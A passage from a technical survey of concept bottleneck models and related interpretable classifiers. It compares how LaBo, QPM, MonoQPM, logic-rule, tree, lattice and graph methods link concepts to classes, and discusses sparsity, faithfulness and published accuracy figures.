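| Total | | 2.5 | | 2.5 |

The model and its prediction are unchanged, but the main reason for "orange" is now the lack of yellow peel. Orange peel now counts against "orange", because this fruit shows less of it than the average training picture. Both columns are correct. The first compares the photograph with one that has none of the concepts, and the second compares it with the training-set average. Unless an explanation states its baseline, readers have to guess which comparison it makes.

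### Explanations of the form "not X"

The lack of yellow peel supports "orange" because a negative score times a negative weight is positive. Oikarinen and colleagues print such concepts with "NOT" in front. For a picture of a Red-headed Woodpecker, their bird model's largest contribution came from "a red head", and "NOT a rosy breast" also added to the total.

"NOT" marks a negative weight in their diagrams of a class and a negative standardised score in their explanations of single images. A negative standardised score only means that the concept scored below average. This can happen in an image where the concept is plainly visible, if most training images show it too.

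Negative weights also depend on which other classes are in the dataset. CIFAR-10 contains small pictures of ten kinds of animals and vehicles, and the weights for "automobile" include "NOT a tail". Lacking a tail separates cars from horses, but countless other negative statements are also true of cars. Checking whether an association is true is therefore a much weaker test for negative associations than for positive ones.

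### Sparse weights and their cost

The Label-Free CBM for ImageNet's 1,000 classes has 4,505 concepts and so about 4.5 million weights. Nobody can read that many, so developers often train the layer to set most of them to zero. Oikarinen and colleagues use a method from Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, who had applied it to ordinary networks, whose features have no names. It adds an elastic-net penalty to the training error. For a regression with weights $\beta$, the method minimises

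$$\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(x_i\cdot\beta+\beta_0-y_i\big)^2+\lambda\Big[\tfrac{1-\alpha}{2}\lVert\beta\rVert_2^2+\alpha\lVert\beta\rVert_1\Big].$$

For classifiers, the usual classification loss replaces the squared error. The term $\lVert\beta\rVert_1$ is the sum of the weights' absolute values. It grows at the same rate for small and large weights, so weights that barely reduce the error become exactly zero. The squared term shrinks large weights but rarely makes any exactly zero. The parameter $\alpha$ sets the mix of the two terms, and $\lambda$ sets their overall strength.

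Wong and colleagues fit a series of models, starting with a $\lambda$ so large that every weight is zero and lowering it step by step. They keep the sparsest model whose validation accuracy is within 5% of the best. Oikarinen and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.99 and choose $\lambda$ so that each class keeps 25 to 35 non-zero weights. On ImageNet, this leaves 34,550 of the 4.5 million weights non-zero.

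Their accuracy figures, in percent, allow one to separate the cost of the concept layer from the cost of sparsity:

| Dataset | Ordinary network | Label-Free CBM, dense | Label-Free CBM, sparse |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.80 | 87.50 | 86.40 |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.10 | 67.93 | 65.13 |
| CUB | 76.70 | 74.25 | 74.31 |
| Places365 (scenes) | 48.56 | 48.25 | 43.68 |
| ImageNet | 76.13 | 74.09 | 71.95 |

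On Places365 nearly the whole loss comes from sparsity. On CUB sparsity cost nothing, probably because the dense layer overfitted the small training set.

One could avoid this drawback by keeping the dense layer and showing people only its largest weights. Wong and colleagues tested how well such a summary represents the model. They used BERT, a language model, trained to tell positive from negative sentences, and restricted the final layer to the five features with the largest weights. The dense layer's accuracy fell from 91.5% to 53.1%, barely better than guessing. Without those five features it still reached 91.3%, so they hardly mattered. The sparse layer got 90.4% with all its features, 90.4% with only its top five, and 50.9% without them. On ImageNet, restricting the layers to ten features per class lowered accuracy by about 16 points for the dense layer and about 2 for the sparse one.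 On ten classes of scenes, however, the dense layer did as well with only its top ten features as with all of them, and nearly as well without those ten.

Sparse layers also helped people predict what the model would do. Wong and colleagues showed annotators visualisations of five features that a model used for an undisclosed class, along with their weights, and asked which of three images the model would score highest for that class. Annotators were right 63% of the time for the sparse model and 36% for the dense one; random guessing would be right 33% of the time.

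However, sparsity made little difference when Oikarinen and colleagues asked crowd workers which of two explanations was more reasonable. The workers saw only the names of the five concepts that contributed most, which were often similar in the sparse and dense models. These five often accounted for 60–70% of the decision in the sparse model, but a few percent in the dense model. For one picture of a poodle, the dense model's top ten concepts included "a ram" and "pepper", and nearly all of the total contribution of 25.3 came from the other 4,512 concepts. A list of top concepts should therefore include their share of the total.

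Sparse weights are also practical to edit. Oikarinen and colleagues looked for mistakes in which the active concepts seemed right but the class was wrong. For example, the model misclassified a hamper as a shopping basket, so they raised the weight from "made of rope or string" to "hamper" and lowered that concept's weight to "shopping basket" by the same amount. Five such edits changed ten weights in total, corrected 38 validation predictions and made 17 correct ones wrong.

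Besides a sparse penalty, another way to get short explanations is to order the concepts. *AnyBottle* trains the classifier on the beginning of an ordered list, cut at varying lengths, so that it can stop early on easy inputs and use more concepts on hard ones. To compare models, *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) ranks concepts by how much masking each one changes the score of the true class. It then removes the concepts one at a time, or restores them one at a time to an empty bottleneck. If a prediction depends on a small set of concepts, accuracy falls quickly as concepts are removed and recovers quickly as they are restored. This measures how concentrated the evidence is, but it doesn't test whether the concepts are true of the class.

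### LaBo: weights that start from a language model

LaBo takes both its concepts and its initial associations from a language model. Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2022), in *Language in a Bottle*, build it in four steps:

1. GPT-3 writes 500 sentences about each class in answer to prompts such as "describe what the axolotl looks like". A smaller language model cuts them into short phrases, and simple rules remove the class names.
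2. A selection algorithm picks a fixed number of phrases for each class, by default 50.
3. CLIP scores each image against all the selected phrases.
4. A linear layer learns the weights. A weight starts higher if the phrase came from GPT-3's description of that class.

In the second step, let $S_y$ be the candidate phrases for class $y$ and $C_y$ the selection. The algorithm tries to maximise

$$\mathcal F(C_y)=\alpha\sum_{c\in C_y}D(c)+\beta\sum_{s\in S_y}m(s),$$

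where $m(s)$ is the cosine similarity, according to CLIP, between candidate $s$ and the selected phrase closest to it, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ weight the two parts. The second part is large when every candidate has a close relative in the selection, so it favours variety over repetition. The first part adds up how well each phrase discriminates between classes:

$$D(c)=\sum_{y'}p(y'\mid c)\,\log p(y'\mid c).$$

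Here $p(y' \mid c)$ is the average CLIP score of the phrase on images of class $y'$, divided by the sum of these averages over all classes. $D$ is highest for a phrase that fits only a few classes. The function $\mathcal F$ is submodular, so a new phrase adds less as the selection grows. For such functions, repeatedly adding the best remaining phrase gives a result within a constant factor of the optimum.

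$D(c)$ doesn't depend on $y$. It is high when a phrase singles out some class, and only GPT-3's sentence connects the phrase to $y$. It also relies on CLIP's scores, which often reflect the object's class more than the named part.

LaBo applies a softmax to the weights in its final layer, which makes them all positive, so it cannot produce an explanation of the form "not X". A phrase can still effectively count against a class if its weight for a rival class is larger, but the list of top concepts will not show this. The softmax also improved average accuracy over 11 datasets, from 81.3% to 85.7% with all the training data.

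A linear classifier on CLIP's image features, without concepts, averaged 87.4% on the same data. With one training image per class, LaBo reached 63.4% and the linear classifier 51.7%. One image per class can hardly correct LaBo's starting weights, so the concept–class associations in this setting must come largely from GPT-3.

Yang and colleagues had people check the associations of models trained on all the data. They randomly drew 20 classes from each dataset, took the five phrases with the largest weights for each class, and collected three judgments per phrase. Factuality is the share of ten real images of the class that annotators think the phrase describes. Groundability is the same share for the ten images that CLIP scores highest for the phrase.

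| Version | Factuality | Groundability |
|---|---|---|
| LaBo | 24.0% | 14.1% |
| Phrases picked at random from the candidates | 22.8% | 22.5% |
| Random starting weights | 14.1% | 20.2% |

On average, then, annotators thought that a top phrase described about a quarter of the images of its class. Some of the shortfall is harmless, since a phrase about a bird's legs can be correct even if many pictures don't show them, and the CIFAR pictures are too small to show details. These explanations are weaker for groundability, where CLIP could choose the ten best matches and annotators still accepted fewer than two of them. These averages are hard to reconcile with Yang and colleagues' description of the bottlenecks as largely factual and groundable. On ImageNet alone, however, LaBo beat both variants and phrases from WordNet and Wikipedia on both measures.

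Much of the factuality comes from the starting weights, since it fell from 24.0% to 14.1% without them. Yet groundability was lower in the full system than in either variant. Yang and colleagues suggest that the selected phrases are more specific and harder for CLIP to recognise. An association can therefore look right because GPT-3 supplied it, even though the score it multiplies measures something other than the concept.

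Li and Huai (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models*, try to control such errors statistically. As in VLG-CBM, a language model proposes the concepts and a detector searches for them. They use calibration images to set how confident the detector must be to accept a concept. Their theorem keeps three expected losses below chosen limits, provided that new images resemble the calibration images in a precise statistical sense. The losses measure whether the accepted concepts discriminate between classes, cover the candidate list and differ from one another. Accepting another concept never raises any of these losses, even if the concept is not in the image. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that the accepted concepts are present.

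### Whether the top concepts fit the class

Lists of top-weighted concepts usually look sensible at first glance, but some include concepts that don't fit the class. LaBo's top three concepts for "badger" include black-and-white striped fur. Its top three for "horse" in CIFAR-10 are a long flowing tail, a soft muzzle and a "large bed in the back for carrying cargo", which presumably belongs to a truck. The list for "frog" includes two short horns, and the list for the texture "pitted" includes "always smooth".

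More recent models make similar errors. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) arranges classes in a tree and uses a separate bottleneck at each branching. Its model correctly identified a painted bunting with a probability of about 99%, but relied on "glossy black back feathers" and "glossy black wings and back" along the way. Those concepts selected a broad group of perching birds, not the species, but they are still false of the male painted bunting, which is blue, red and green.

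Neither such examples nor the well-chosen ones in most papers show how common the errors are. A model with hundreds of classes has thousands of top concepts, so its developers can always find a few good ones. Also, when a language model wrote the concept list from the class names, a weight looks sensible as long as it connects a class to a concept written for that class, even if the concept's score measures something else. Oikarinen and colleagues show weights and explanations for randomly chosen classes and images, which prevents them from picking good examples but doesn't show what the scores measure. They also had GPT-3 generate a new concept list for ImageNet. Accuracy stayed at about 72%, but the explanations of the same images used partly different concepts with different contributions, all of which they considered relevant.

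A convincing test would draw classes at random, check their top concepts against known attributes or real images, and compare the result with a baseline. LaBo's ratings follow this procedure, and they are much less favorable than the examples.

*CBX-Bench* (Karadag, Oklan and colleagues, 2026) tested how people judge explanations for 300 randomly selected images from three datasets. People compared pairs of explanations from three models, where each explanation listed the five largest contributions to the predicted class. Three people judged every pair, but all three agreed on only 31.4% of the 900 comparisons, and there was no majority on 12.1%. One person's impression that an explanation is sensible, including a paper author's, is therefore weak evidence.

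To rank further models, Karadag and colleagues used a panel of five multimodal language models, which matched 70.7% of people's clear preferences, compared with 50% expected by chance. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, the panel ranked the explanations of the most accurate of five models (84.1%) last. Karadag and colleagues caution that a preferred explanation need not be faithful. Their display also rescales the five contributions to add up to one, so a list that accounts for a few percent of the total looks as complete as one that accounts for most of it.

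### The same sum in language models

Additive explanations also work for text. Wong and colleagues examined a version of BERT trained to detect toxic comments without treating mentions of religions, nationalities or sexual identities as signs of toxicity. In a sparse version of its final layer, the signs of the weights showed that such words no longer counted towards "toxic" but strongly against it. They made up 43% of the words that characterised the model's features for non-toxic comments. The researchers confirmed the effect by appending "christianity" to comments that the model had correctly labelled toxic. In their examples, this lowered scores of 0.51 or 0.52 to below the threshold of 0.5.

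Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, built a concept layer into a model that generates text. Steerling-8B, from the company Guide Labs, has 8 billion parameters and writes by filling in masked tokens, the words or word pieces of a text. At each position, an ordinary language model computes a list of activations $h$, called the hidden state, and a final linear layer turns it into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Steerling-8B first splits the hidden state into three parts:

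$$h=\hat k+\hat u+\varepsilon,\qquad \hat k=\sum_i k_i K_i,\qquad \hat u=\sum_j u_j U_j.$$

The first part, $\hat k$, comes from known concepts, each with a name, a learned vector $K_i$ and a score $k_i$ between 0 and 1. The second part, $\hat u$, has the same form, but its concepts are ones that the model found in training and that have no names. The residual $\varepsilon$ is whatever remains. Because the final layer is linear, the score of token $y$ is a sum as well:

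$$\ell_y=\sum_i k_i\,(K_i\cdot W_y)+\hat u\cdot W_y+\varepsilon\cdot W_y,$$

where $W_y$ is the final layer's list of weights for that token. The tokens take the place of classes, and $K_i\cdot W_y$ does the job of the weight between a concept and a class. To explain a longer passage, Madsen and colleagues add up each concept's contributions over its tokens.

The sum is exact, but that alone is no sign that the named concepts matter. Since $\varepsilon$ is defined as what the other two parts leave over, the three would add up to $h$ even if the known concepts were useless. What matters is how much of the score comes from the known part. Several features of the training are meant to increase it or keep it clean:

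- The model learns to predict concept labels.
- Training randomly drops the residual, so that the model cannot depend on it.
- At some steps, the correct concept labels replace the predicted scores, which limits leakage.
- A penalty discourages the unknown part from duplicating the known one.

Madsen and colleagues report that larger models rely more on the concepts and less on the residual. The loss in performance seems moderate. Steerling-8B's benchmark average was within about 10% of those of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times more compute.

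Madsen and colleagues distinguish causal faithfulness, where the contributions correctly predict the effect of changing a concept score, from semantic faithfulness, where the concept's description is accurate. In their example, a concept called "sports" also encodes gender. Its contribution to a token is still calculated exactly, but its name leaves out gender.

The labels leave room for such errors. An automatic annotator assigned more than 33,000 concepts to over a trillion tokens of text, and a label only records that a concept occurs somewhere in a passage. If $k_{i,t}$ is the score of concept $i$ at token $t$, training compares the label with

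$$1-\prod_{t}(1-k_{i,t}),$$

the probability that the concept occurs at least once among the passage's masked tokens. A high score at any one of them satisfies the label, even if the concept has nothing to do with that token.

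## Binary assignments, rules, trees and graphs that link concepts to classes

A weight matrix can have thousands of entries, and a person has to compare each one across classes to interpret it. Several research groups replace the matrix with a simpler structure: a yes-or-no assignment, a logical rule, a tree of successive choices, or a graph of permitted links.

A small bird task helps to compare them. All its numbers are invented.

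| Concept | Black-billed Cuckoo | Yellow-billed Cuckoo | American Crow | Scores for a photograph of a Black-billed Cuckoo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| black bill | yes | no | yes | 0.9 |
| yellow bill | no | yes | no | 0.1 |
| white underparts | yes | yes | no | 0.8 |
| black wings | no | no | yes | 0.1 |

### Binary assignment: five features per class

*QPM* (Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025) gives every class a short list of features and adds up their values to get the class's total, with no weights or bias. In the bird task, the Black-billed Cuckoo's list could be "black bill" and "white underparts", which gives 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7. "Yellow bill" and "white underparts" give the Yellow-billed Cuckoo 0.9, and "black bill" and "black wings" give the crow 1.0. Both cuckoos' lists include "white underparts", so the 0.8 difference between their totals comes entirely from the bill.

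The features in a real QPM have no names. They come from an ordinary network, which in the main experiments has 2,048 of them. An extra training term encourages features to respond to different places in the image. For CUB, the researchers keep 50 features and give each of the 200 species five. Let $s_d$ be 1 if the model keeps feature $d$, and $w_{cd}$ be 1 if that feature is on the list of class $c$. A solver then maximises

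$$\sum_{c,d} a_{cd}\,w_{cd}\,s_d \;-\; \sum_{d,d'} r_{dd'}\,s_d\,s_{d'} \;+\; \sum_d b_d\,s_d .$$

The number $a_{cd}$ is the correlation, over the training images, between the activation of feature $d$ and membership in class $c$. The number $r_{dd'}$ is high when two features correlate with the same classes, so the second term penalises redundant features. The last term favours features that respond to a small area. The solution has to meet three constraints:

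$$\sum_d s_d = 50, \qquad \sum_d w_{cd}\,s_d = 5 \;\text{ for every } c, \qquad \sum_d w_{cd}\,w_{c'd}\,s_d < 5 \;\text{ for } c \neq c'.$$

The third prevents two classes from having the same list. The unknowns are all 0 or 1 and are multiplied together, so this is a binary quadratic program. To keep the problem manageable, the solver starts with looser constraints and adds stricter ones for the classes that violate them. Solving usually takes less than 4 hours for birds or cars and about 11 hours for ImageNet. Afterwards the network trains further with the lists fixed, and the features adapt to their classes.

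Each of the 50 bird features helps identify 20 species on average. A feature that detected only one species would not help identify the other 19, so training pushes each feature towards something its species have in common.

| Model (accuracy in %) | Features per class | CUB | Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 2,048 | 86.6 | 92.1 | 76.1 |
| Sparse linear layer | 5 | 78.0 | 86.8 | 58.0 |
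| QPM | 5 | 85.1 | 91.8 | 74.2 |

The sparse layer uses the elastic-net method of Wong and colleagues on fixed features. QPM also retrains its features, which probably explains much of its lead. Norrenbrock and colleagues cropped the photographs in this comparison to the bird, which made them easier to classify than usual.

They also scored the features themselves. On CUB, the five features of a class responded to different parts of the image more often than in the ordinary network (a diversity score of 90.1% against 57.7%). The features' activations also split more cleanly into high and low values (96.0% against 74.4%). The researchers did not score whether a person could recognise what a feature detects because this is hard to measure, and they expected some features to have several meanings.

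Another score, structural grounding, measures whether species with similar human-marked attributes also have similar class lists. For the 25 pairs of species whose marked attributes are most alike, it divides the similarity of their lists by the similarity of their attributes. QPM scored 47.9%, and the ordinary network 34.0%. When each list has five features, the similarity of two lists is the fraction of features they share. QPM's score therefore means that these pairs shared at most 2.4 of their five features on average.

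The published examples are tidier than that. Shiny and Bronzed Cowbirds differ in a single feature, which responds to the Bronzed Cowbird's red eye, and the eye is also the part that people marked. The feature lists for Rottweiler and Doberman differ only in a feature of the head. When a photograph didn't show a Doberman's head, the model classified the dog as a Rottweiler, an error that a person could have predicted from the lists.

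In *DINO-QPM*, Zimmermann, Norrenbrock and Rosenhahn (2026) attach the same kind of assignment to DINOv2, a large pretrained image network that they leave unchanged. A small trainable network converts DINOv2's description of each image patch into new features, which the model averages over the image. The model reached 88.3% accuracy on uncropped CUB photographs, slightly above the 87.9% of a linear classifier that uses DINOv2's own summary of the image. On average, 95.0% of the evidence for the predicted class fell inside a slightly enlarged outline of the bird, compared with 42.6% for the linear classifier.

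In one example, Brewer's and Rusty Blackbirds share four features, and a feature located at the beak, which birdwatchers also use, helps to tell them apart. However, the outline test covers the whole bird, so it cannot confirm that a feature depends on the beak, let alone that it measures the beak's shape.

### One feature, several meanings

A feature used for 20 species may not correspond to anything they all share. Training rewards high values on images of any of these species, but the feature can respond to one trait in some of them and an unrelated trait in the rest. Researchers call such features polysemantic. *MonoQPM* (Norrenbrock, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) shows one that is used for both white seabirds and sparrows.

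MonoQPM takes a finished QPM and splits its features, one at a time:

1. It collects the training images of the feature's classes that the model classifies correctly.
2. For each image, it records how much of each channel in the network's earlier layers is active.
3. It compresses this record to a single number per image, chosen to separate the classes as well as possible.
4. It fits bell curves to these numbers. A standard criterion that penalises extra curves decides how many there are, and each curve counts as one meaning.
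5. It assigns each class to the meanings that its images fit. A class can have more than one: the Parakeet Auklet belongs to both the seabird and the sparrow meaning.

To test this, the researchers merged CUB with a dataset of 196 types of car. Birds and cars have hardly anything in common except colour, and cars of one type come in many colours, so a feature used for both almost certainly has at least two meanings. QPM learned many such features. In about 62% of the pairs of classes that shared a feature, both classes came from the same dataset. After MonoQPM split the features, without any information about which classes were birds, the figure was 100% in all three networks tested this way.

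Separating two traits of birds is harder than separating birds from cars, and there is no list of right answers to check the result against. Norrenbrock and colleagues therefore also measured whether splitting features improves prediction sets. A prediction set is a list of classes that contains the correct one with a chosen frequency, say 88% of the time, and shorter lists are more useful. The method they emphasise adds classes to the set, starting with the most probable, until their probabilities add up to a threshold. If a feature has two meanings, an image with one of them also raises the totals of classes that only have the other, and these unlikely classes lengthen the set.

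On ImageNet, MonoQPM's sets at 88% coverage were 66% as long as QPM's. The next table reports fuzziness, a summary over all coverage levels, where lower is better. The column "Similar classes grouped" shows a simple baseline that splits features into two on average by grouping classes with similar weights in the original network.

| Dataset | Meanings per feature (MonoQPM) | QPM | Similar classes grouped | MonoQPM | Ordinary network |
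|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 2.58 | 2.75 | 2.00 | 1.97 | 2.05 |
| Cars | 2.38 | 1.92 | 1.39 | 1.47 | 1.48 |
| Birds and cars | 2.64 | 3.82 | 2.71 | 2.69 | 3.05 |
| ImageNet | 4.93 | 20.46 | 17.03 | 16.45 | 5.49 |

Splitting the original features helped on every dataset, which is good evidence that they mixed different things together. It is weaker evidence that each part is a single concept, because the baseline, which does not search for concepts, did nearly as well, and better on cars. MonoQPM left the quality of the model's probabilities almost unchanged, while the baseline usually made it slightly worse. On a Swin transformer, which lacks the on-off units MonoQPM relies on, MonoQPM also made the probabilities worse.

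MonoQPM's explanations of single images are also limited because the stated meaning of a feature is not independent evidence for the class. To decide which meaning is present, the model finds which of the feature's classes has the highest total and marks that class's meanings as active. This guarantees that the top prediction stays the same, but the model then infers "seabird trait" partly from having predicted a seabird.

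### Logic rules

A rule specifies a combination of concepts, such as "black bill and white underparts", that is enough for a class. Models differ in how closely the rule is tied to the prediction.

Logic-explained networks, including the entropy-based version, are neural networks that predict the class from concepts. Training pushes the network to use few concepts per class. Developers then extract a rule by listing the combinations of concepts for which the network predicts the class. The network still makes the predictions, so the rule can disagree with them.

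Deep concept reasoning closes that gap. For each input, a neural network generates a rule, and the model evaluates the rule on the concept scores to get the class. But the rules can differ from one input to the next, so nobody can review them all beforehand. Concept memory reasoning solves this by learning a limited set of rules for each class and using a neural network to select among them.

Debot, Barbiero and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Hierarchical Concept Reasoning through Attention-Guided Graph Learning*, extend the last design so that rules predict most of the concepts as well. Each rule gives every concept one of three roles: it must be present, it must be absent, or it doesn't matter. If $P_k$ is the set of concepts that rule $k$ requires and $N_k$ the set that it excludes, the rule's value is

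$$\ell_k(c) = \prod_{j \in P_k} c_j \prod_{j \in N_k} (1 - c_j).$$

Before evaluating a rule, the model turns every concept score into a 1 or a 0, with the cut-off at 50%. The value is therefore 1 if the rule holds and 0 if it doesn't. The prediction averages over the stored rules, using the probabilities that the selecting network gives them:

$$p(y = 1) = \sum_k p(\text{rule } k)\,\ell_k(c).$$

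Suppose the model has two rules for the Black-billed Cuckoo:

- Rule 1: black bill, no yellow bill, white underparts.
- Rule 2: no black bill, no yellow bill, white underparts.

The second rule could be useful for photographs in which a leaf hides the bill. In the example photograph, the scores of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.8 become 1, 0 and 1. Rule 1 gives 1 × (1 − 0) × 1 = 1, and rule 2 gives (1 − 1) × (1 − 0) × 1 = 0. If the selecting network gives rule 1 a probability of 90%, the result is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9.

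These two rules also show how the method can go wrong. For any bird with white underparts and no yellow bill, exactly one of them holds, so the selecting network can produce either answer by choosing between them. Because the network receives a summary of the image as well as the concepts, it could recognise the species directly and then pick whichever rule gives the right result. If the bill were hidden in a photograph of a Black-billed Cuckoo, one of the reasons given for the correct prediction would be that the bird's bill is not black.

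Debot and colleagues prove that two rules per class are enough for the model to match any neural network classifier, whatever the concepts are. They present this as a strength, and it allows high accuracy with an incomplete concept set, but it also means the rules need not restrict what the model can predict. They add a training term that favours rules resembling the combinations of concepts in the data, which should make odd rules less common.

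People can inspect the stored rules, and software can check them against requirements such as "never predict a crow without black wings". The model also arranges the concepts in a hierarchy by learning a priority for each one. A rule for one concept may use only concepts of higher priority, which prevents circular definitions. The concepts at the top have no rules. A neural network predicts them directly from the image, so that step remains opaque.

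Kazmierczak, Cohen and Clausel (2026), in *CHOQOLATE*, use a softer kind of rule, halfway between a weighted sum and logic. For scores $u_j$ between 0 and 1, they compute

$$\sum_j a_j u_j + \sum_{j<l} \big( b_{jl} \min(u_j, u_l) + c_{jl} \max(u_j, u_l) \big),$$

where the weights are never negative and add up to 1. The minimum behaves like "and", because it is high only if both scores are. For "black bill and white underparts" it gives 0.8 in the example photograph, and for "yellow bill and white underparts" it gives 0.1. The maximum behaves like "or". Since no weight is negative, a concept can never lower a total.

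The model applies this formula twice, first to merge concepts into a few nodes and then to compute the classes from the nodes. Kazmierczak and colleagues chose this design because CLIP's scores for related concepts rise and fall together. For example, a cat's "tail" score can be high in a picture that shows only its face. A node that combines hair, muzzle and tail doesn't distinguish between them. Merging concepts loses detail. With eight nodes for the 200 species of CUB, accuracy was 34.2%, close to the 35.8% of the best competing method with the same number of nodes.

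### Trees

A tree reaches the class through a series of choices. In the bird task, the first choice could be between crows and cuckoos, based on the wings and underparts, and the second between the two cuckoos, based on the bill. Some developers replace the linear layer with a decision tree that learns which concepts to use. In a "soft" tree, though, every branching point receives all the concepts and every end point contributes to the prediction, so the path a person reads is only the most probable of many.

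*Concept Flow Models* gives each branching point in a tree its own small set of concepts. To build the tree, an algorithm averages the CLIP image vectors of each class and repeatedly merges the most similar classes into groups. A language model names the groups and proposes concepts, and a sparse regression picks the most useful ones for each branching point. At each branching point, a softmax over the weighted concept scores gives the probability of each branch. The probability of a class is the product of the probabilities along its path, times a learned correction. If the example photograph goes to "cuckoos" with 95% probability and then to "Black-billed Cuckoo" with 96%, the product is about 91%.

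Concepts at branching points off the path have no say in these choices. This greatly reduces the number of concepts behind each class at similar accuracy:

| Dataset | Flat model (LaBo): accuracy, concepts per class | Concept Flow Model: accuracy, concepts per class |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.9%, 58 | 91.6%, 7 |
| CUB | 65.1%, 358 | 65.7%, 109 |
| TinyImageNet | 69.9%, 369 | 70.8%, 92 |

A reader can follow seven concepts but not 109, and the published diagrams show only the top three at each branching point. With a fixed number of concepts, deeper trees were also less accurate, because each branching point had fewer concepts and mistakes accumulated along the path.

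A tidy path can also be wrong at every step. One diagram traces a Belted Kingfisher through "Songbirds & Passerines" and "Colorful & Varied Perching", but a kingfisher is neither a songbird nor a passerine. The active concepts include "orange streaks", which the pictured bird doesn't have, and "vocal sac", a feature of frogs.

Accuracy doesn't reliably show whether the tree groups the classes well. When the developers grouped the classes at random, accuracy fell only from 92.3% to 90.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 65.8% to 60.4% on CUB. It fell more on TinyImageNet, from 71.2% to 60.4%.

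### Lattices

Each class has only one place in a tree. The Black-billed Cuckoo resembles the other cuckoo in its underparts and the crow in its bill, and a tree can record only one of these similarities, while a lattice can record both. In *Formal Concept Lattices are Good Semantic Scaffolds for Concept-Based Learning*, Vemuri, Adhikari and colleagues (2026) build a lattice from a table of classes and attributes like the one for the bird task.

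The lattice consists of pairs $\langle A, B\rangle$, where $A$ is a set of classes and $B$ a set of attributes. $B$ must contain exactly the attributes that all classes in $A$ share, and $A$ exactly the classes that have all attributes in $B$. Mathematicians call such a pair a formal concept, which is a different thing from a concept in a bottleneck model. The bird table yields these pairs, apart from the two trivial ones at the top and bottom:

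- both cuckoos, with white underparts
- Black-billed Cuckoo and American Crow, with a black bill
- each species alone, with its own two attributes

Pairs with more classes and fewer attributes are more general. Vemuri and colleagues use the general levels of the lattice to train the early parts of a network and the specific levels to train the later parts. To match levels to stages of the network, they group the images by their activations at each stage, with as many groups as there are classes, and calculate the average number of classes per group. They then assign each lattice level to the earliest stage whose groups average no more classes than the pairs at that level contain.

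Each chosen stage predicts its attributes and uses them to predict which classes are still possible. The next stage multiplies its class scores by the previous stage's probabilities, so a class that drops out early rarely returns. An explanation might first narrow the possible classes to four furry animals with whiskers and then to the two domesticated ones. If the model mistakes a dog for an elephant, a person can correct the general attributes at the stage where "dog" dropped out.

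The lattice model reached 91.9% on a 100-class version of ImageNet, compared with 88.3% for a standard CBM. On a dataset of animals, it reached 92.1%, compared with 90.4% for the CBM. Vemuri and colleagues then switched off a random 1% of the attributes in the lattice model and in a second model, whose hierarchy GPT-4 had written.

| Dataset | Lattice: before, after | GPT-4 hierarchy: before, after |
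|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 100 classes | 91.9%, 60.6% | 91.5%, 89.2% |
| Animals (AwA2) | 92.1%, 91.5% | 92.7%, 92.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 79.5%, 51.1% | 80.4%, 76.2% |

They take the GPT-4 version's small losses as a sign of leakage, because the model hardly needed the missing attributes. That is possible, but a model with overlapping attributes could also lose 1% of them without harm, and the lattice model's 31-point fall may simply mean that it is fragile. By their reasoning, the lattice model would also have leaked on the animal dataset, the only one of the three for which experts wrote the attribute table. A language model supplied the other two tables.

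### Graphs of permitted links

The methods described so far learn which concepts go with which class or derive the links from data. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) introduces CREAM, in which a designer instead draws a graph of which concepts may influence each other and which may influence each class. The model sets all other connections to zero and learns weights for the ones in the graph.

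For photographs of clothing, the graph leads from "clothes" to "tops" and from there to the classes T-shirt, pullover and shirt. A prediction of "T-shirt" can therefore rest on only one concept, "tops". This explanation is very short, but "tops" doesn't distinguish a T-shirt from a shirt. For such cases, CREAM can add a channel with one unnamed number per class. Training switches this channel off at random so that the model still uses the concepts.

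The researchers compared versions with and without the channel. The first row shows a linear classifier's performance with the true concepts, and the last row shows a related method, the causally reliable CBM.

| Model (class accuracy in %) | Clothing, 8 concepts | Clothing, 11 concepts | CUB | Smiling faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True concepts | 60.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 84.5 |
| Standard CBM | 91.2 | 92.0 | 73.8 | 79.3 |
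| CREAM without the extra channel | 57.1 | 92.3 | 71.1 | 80.7 |
| CREAM with the extra channel | 92.4 | 92.4 | 72.9 | 80.9 |
| Causally reliable CBM | 92.0 | 92.0 | – | 76.2 |

Restricting the links lowered accuracy on CUB by 2.7 points, or by less than one point with the extra channel, and didn't lower it on faces. Concept accuracy on CUB rose from 80.9% to 85.7%. The large difference was on clothing with eight concepts, where the standard CBM was 31 points more accurate than predictions from the true concepts, which was only possible because it used information that its concept names don't cover. CREAM without the extra channel stayed below 60%, so its lower accuracy better reflects how much the eight concepts can explain. The extra channel brings accuracy back up to 92.4%, but no named concept explains the 35 points it adds.

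Further tests on the same data indicate that the restriction on links from concepts to classes is the one that matters. Limiting only these links brought accuracy down to 57.3%, while limiting only the links between concepts left it at 90.3%, far above what the true concepts allow. When the links from concepts to classes are unrestricted, the classifier can predict a class using small variations in the scores of concepts that have nothing to do with it.

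The graph records the designer's beliefs, and a wrong graph would give equally neat explanations. Kalampalikis and colleagues do not claim that its links are causal. Causally reliable CBMs, by contrast, arrange concepts and classes in a graph without cycles that is meant to follow cause and effect. They compute each concept or class from its parents with a linear equation, which makes the steps between concepts readable as well.

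In this comparison, the stricter form could not represent the two-way links between bird concepts that the researchers wanted for CUB, and it was the least accurate model in the table on smiling faces. Correcting the first few concepts on the faces hardly changed its accuracy. On the clothing data, it took 12 to 15 times as long to train as a standard CBM, while CREAM took about twice as long. The researchers who developed the competing method ran this comparison and chose the graphs.

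### The four links on one photograph

Suppose a second photograph of the Black-billed Cuckoo is identical except that the bill is in shade, which lowers the "black bill" score from 0.9 to 0.45. The graph model in the table reuses the weights from the first cuckoo example. For the crow, it uses weights of 1 for "black bill" and 3 for "black wings".

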